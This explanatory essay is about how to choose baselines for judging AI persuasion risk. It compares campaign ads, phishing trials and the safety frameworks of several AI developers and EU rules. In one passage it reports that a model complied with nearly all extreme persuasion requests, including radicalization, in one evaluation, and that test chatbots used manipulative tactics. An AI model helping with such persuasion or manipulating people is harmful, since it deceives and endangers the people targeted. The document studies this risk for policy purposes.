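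Repeated contact counts as volume unless the message changes in response to what the person said last time. Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations. They expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, although keeping people talking would also cost more. Repetition can also make messages less effective. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. One Ohio voter in the same article was getting up to five a day. A chatbot that remembers a voter's worries might be less tiresome than another copy of the same text, but campaigns are also likely to send more messages if sending them is almost free.

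Each persuaded voter matters more in a close election, however the campaign persuaded them. Suppose a state with 5 million voters is heading for a margin of 0.3 percentage points, or 15,000 votes. The losing side needs slightly more than 7,500 people to switch, which would cost about $750,000 at $100 each. If tailoring made the same budget 5 per cent more effective, it would win another 375 people and move the margin by 750 votes. The extra votes would change the result only if the campaign would otherwise have lost by fewer than 750 votes and its opponent were not tailoring its messages too.

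## Should existing technology be the baseline in risk assessment?

If a model's tailored political messages are only about 5 per cent more persuasive than its generic ones, a regulator might decide that tailoring needs no special rules. The regulator would then be judging a technology by the risk it adds, not by the total harm people do with it. Researchers, AI developers and lawmakers have not agreed on this approach, and several use a different baseline or none at all.

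### What marginal risk means

The idea became prominent in a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that define a trained model) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and scams, and found that most past studies hadn't assessed marginal risk. They thought the dispute was so heated partly because studies had analysed different parts of the problem.

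Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Here they are applied to phishing:

1. Specify the threat. "AI manipulation" is too vague to assess, but "a criminal working alone sends tailored phishing emails to university staff" is specific enough.
2. Work out the existing risk. The criminal could already send everyone the same generic email, which 3.9 per cent of recipients clicked in the trial by Czybik and colleagues.
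3. Identify the existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Estimate what the model adds. In the same trial, 10.0 per cent of people clicked on emails tailored by a model, or about six more people in every hundred.
5. Judge how hard the addition is to defend against. A filter that looks for thousands of identical emails may miss emails that all differ, but a login that requires a second device still helps however good the email is.
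6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The trial counted clicks, for example, not stolen passwords or money.

The same steps lead to a different answer for a well-funded political campaign. It already has targeted ads, which seem to persuade few people late in a general election, and it faces an opponent who replies to everything it says. Tailoring by a model would increase that small effect by a small percentage.

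### What a baseline is good for

Restricting a language model prevents only the harm it adds to what existing technology would cause. Suppose a dishonest campaign could mislead 1,000 people with a language model and 950 with ordinary ads. Banning the model would protect 50 people, but an assessor who ignored ordinary ads would credit the ban with protecting 1,000. If ordinary ads can cause most of the harm, a rule against misleading ads of any kind would prevent much more harm than a rule about AI.

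Chen and colleagues similarly note that most earlier studies of persuasive chatbots did not include a human persuader or a standard campaign ad for comparison. Those studies can show that chatbots persuade people, but not that they threaten democracy more than existing campaigns do.

The right baseline also depends on who is making the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider that customers may use a rival's model if it doesn't. A legislature that can restrict every model at once should compare the present with a world without them. The company could therefore honestly report that its model adds almost no risk, while the legislature could find that such models together add a great deal.

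### Objections to the baseline

One objection to this baseline is that existing technology may already do serious harm, so being no worse is a low standard. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam is no better off because a human could have written it. This is a good reason to compensate victims and fund protection against scams, but it doesn't show that restricting the model would have saved anyone. People may also mistake "low marginal risk" for "low risk", especially when the increase is given as a percentage. A 5 per cent increase sounds small even if it means 50,000 more victims on top of a million. Assessments should therefore report both the total number of victims and the number added.

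A baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose a company's rule lets each new model do up to 10 per cent more harm than the last, and every model does 5 per cent more. After ten releases, harm has grown by 63 per cent, even though every release complied with the rule. A company could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. But in 2030, a comparison with 2021 would show how much AI had changed the world, not what withdrawing one model would achieve if a dozen similar ones were available.

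Existing ad platforms complicate the comparison because they already use large AI models to rank ads. If assessors include those models in the baseline, they won't count the models' effects as AI risk, however large those effects become. But little online advertising now runs without such models, so a baseline that left them out would be hypothetical. Assessors can deal with this by describing the baseline precisely, for example as human-written ads delivered by Meta's system in a given month, and assessing the delivery system separately.

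A baseline suited to rich campaigns will also give the wrong estimate of the risk from people who never had their tools. In the phishing trial, emails tailored by humans got more clicks than those tailored by a model. A gang with skilled writers would get fewer clicks per email by switching to a model, although it would save on labour. A criminal who could previously send only generic emails would get more than twice as many clicks. Each kind of user needs a separate baseline. Some people who gain new tools will be harmless or useful, such as a candidate with little money, and an assessment that counts only misuse will leave out that benefit.

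The hardest objection to answer is that comparing outcomes can miss the harm done by manipulation itself. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, such as a bad decision, from process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. If a chatbot that frightens people into a decision replaced an honest ad that persuaded the same number, the uplift in outcomes would be zero, yet people would have a worse reason for what they do. Assessors could detect this by counting manipulative tactics in both the old and new messages. Akbulut and colleagues counted them in chatbot replies, which gives no rate for ordinary ads.

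### Three rules applied to one model

The choice of rule can change whether a use is restricted. In the invented example below, three groups use the same model to deceive people. An uplift rule restricts a use if the model adds more than 20 victims per 100,000 people contacted. An absolute rule restricts it if there are more than 100 victims in total, regardless of how many there would be without the model.

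| Use | Victims without the model | Victims with it | Uplift rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ads by a large campaign | 200 | 210 | Allow | Restrict |
| Scam emails by a beginner | 10 | 60 | Restrict | Allow |
| Scam emails by an organized gang | 240 | 300 | Restrict | Restrict |

The absolute rule would stop the campaign from using the model, which would spare only 10 of its 210 victims. The same rule would let the beginner keep using the model, although it has multiplied the beginner's victims by six. The uplift rule handles both cases better, but it would not protect the 200 people whom the campaign's ads deceive even without the model.

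A third rule could use both numbers. If it restricted a use only when both the increase and the total exceeded their limits, it would stop the gang but still miss the beginner. A better version would use the increase to decide whether to restrict the model, and the total to decide whether to act against the practice itself, whatever technology people use for it. The developer would then try to block both kinds of scam, while the authorities would pursue the gang and the misleading ads.

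Existing technology is therefore a good baseline for deciding whether to restrict a model, if the assessor states its date and whose tools it describes. It does not show whether people have enough protection. The limits of 20 and 100 are value judgements, so no experiment can set them.

### OpenAI

Until April 2025, OpenAI formally tracked persuasion as one of the risks when it tested new models. It rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for political persuasion, mainly because people judged the model's arguments persuasive. Chen and colleagues argue that this rating could have been much too high or much too low, because such judgements are a poor guide to whether people change their minds. Such a rating also wouldn't show how many more minds a model could change than a campaign ad.

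OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked categories. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and emphasizes its definition of severe harm. Its stated reason is therefore closer to an argument that the harm falls below an absolute threshold than to an argument that ads already do the same thing.

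The "net new" criterion uses existing tools, such as those available in 2021, as its baseline. It counts a risk only if the same actor could not already cause the harm with those tools at the same scale or cost. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with each release, and specifying the same actor keeps an assessor from comparing a beginner with a professional.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in the risk categories it still tracks if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

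OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, and supports a technical standard for recording where media came from.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also objected to the removal, and argued more generally that a company can't rely on defending only against threats it can describe in detail. That argument also applies to assessing marginal risk, because that method starts from a specific threat. A developer can partly make up for this by continuing to run general tests of persuasion, even with no particular misuse in mind.

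### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind still treats manipulation as a possible source of severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, sets an "exploratory" capability level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI.

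Before releasing a model that has reached the level, Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models. If similar models are already public and have few safeguards, it judges the marginal risk of releasing its own to be low. It therefore defines dangerous capabilities relative to a world without generative AI, but decides on release relative to the world as it is now, including those models. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

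The 2026 revision also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers risks from biological and other weapons, AI research, and misaligned models, but not manipulation. A model that made ordinary fraud somewhat more common might therefore not reach any of the framework's levels.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for manipulation. Of 610 participants in Britain, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

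The chatbot did better than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Its results were not near the thresholds for a closer review.

Flashcards are a weak substitute for a world without generative AI, because that world also contains targeted ads, canvassers and professional fraudsters. A campaign's best ad would probably be harder to beat, so comparing a chatbot with flashcards is more likely to exaggerate its advantage over existing methods than to understate it, at least among people who agree to a conversation. The comparison does not measure how much it would cost to reach those people.

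Comparing models with each other may also miss small increases. Even if 421 people had used each model, the study could not reliably have detected differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 25. The exact threshold depends on how well people's earlier views predict their later ones. Several generations could each add 2 points without the researchers finding a significant change. Comparing every model with the same flashcards and tracking the total gain over them would help reveal a gradual rise.

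King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, summarizes Google DeepMind's later, larger studies and cautions that people's behaviour in a controlled experiment may not predict what they do elsewhere. Success in one subject area did not predict success in another, and the model was least effective on health. A single overall manipulation score could therefore hide a problem in a particular area. The company has continued this work, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a manipulation assessment with independent outside testing.

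A model can fall below a capability threshold and still help with plainly harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request in the evaluation. Google DeepMind's outside testers had reported a low rate of overtly harmful responses across about 75,000 prompts, so the results seem to depend heavily on what testers ask and how they score the answers.

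For misuse such as terrorist recruitment, ad targeting is the wrong baseline because advertising platforms do not knowingly sell ads for it. A better comparison would be a human recruiter, who can talk to only a few people at a time.

### Anthropic and other assessments

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic had run persuasion tests earlier that year, using human writing as the baseline. According to Chen and colleagues, participants said how much they supported a claim, read an argument by a person or a model, and then gave their view again. The tests measured changes in attitude, which the assessment of o1 mostly did not.

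Chen and colleagues had other doubts about the tests. People who read the human-written arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across different claims, when it should have compared them on the same claim. If the human arguments happened to cover claims on which people rarely change their minds, the models would have looked more persuasive than they were.

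Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses something closer to an absolute threshold. It places models in a green, yellow or red zone. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for suspending development or release. Most of the models tested were yellow for persuasion and manipulation because they could substantially shift the opinions of people or of other models. This result does not show that they influence opinions better than existing methods do. The professional canvassers tested by Hackenburg and colleagues also changed people's minds, and might be yellow by the same standard.

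xAI has also begun to report on the subject. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cybersecurity and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, summarizes evidence and does not set limits for developers. Its 2026 edition mainly compares AI-generated content with human-written content. It concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective at changing beliefs in experiments, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. Matching a human writer is easier than improving on a campaign that already has good writers, targeting data and a budget for testing.

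### European rules on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on an absolute test of harm rather than a comparison with existing technology. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company could hardly defend itself by showing that an ordinary ad would have done the same damage.

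The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and it specifically mentions personalized targeting. Its definition of this risk includes models that significantly enhance people's ability to persuade or deceive. The word "enhance" implies a comparison, but the definition doesn't specify a baseline, so a developer could choose one that makes its model look safe.

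A test based on significant harm is also hard to apply before a model's release, because researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants. Akbulut and colleagues therefore study minor harms and also count manipulative tactics. They add that harm too small to matter much to one person could become serious across a society. A legal threshold applied to each victim separately might not cover such harm.

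### How political ad rules change the baseline

The baseline can also differ between countries. Since October 2025, EU rules have allowed online political advertisers to target people using personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political ads. The rules forbid profiling based on sensitive information such as ethnicity or political opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with rules they said were too difficult to apply.

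An American campaign that doesn't use a chatbot can still buy targeted ads on Facebook or YouTube. A French or German campaign can't, so it would have to rely on methods such as posters, unpaid posts and canvassing. If those methods reach fewer people or persuade them less, the same chatbot would add more in Europe than in the United States.

However, Meta's and Google's withdrawal also makes some uses of AI harder. A campaign can't pay those platforms to show model-tailored political ads. It probably also couldn't use Meta ads to invite voters to talk to a political chatbot, which is how Chen and colleagues recruited some of their participants. The largest uplift in Europe will therefore probably come from channels that don't depend on those ads, such as text messages, unpaid posts or a chatbot that people already use. Covert operators who use fake accounts never relied on buying political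 ads openly, so the rules change their baseline much less.

These differences can make an uplift rule misleading for comparing countries. Suppose misleading political messages deceive 200 people per 100,000 in a country with targeted ads, and a language model raises this to 210. In a country without such ads, they deceive 60 people per 100,000, and the same model raises this to 90. An uplift rule with a limit of 20 extra victims per 100,000 would restrict the model only in the second country. That may be the right decision about the model, since restricting it would protect 30 people per 100,000 there and only 10 in the first country. But the first country would still have more than twice as many victims, and it could protect far more people by changing its advertising rules than by restricting the model.
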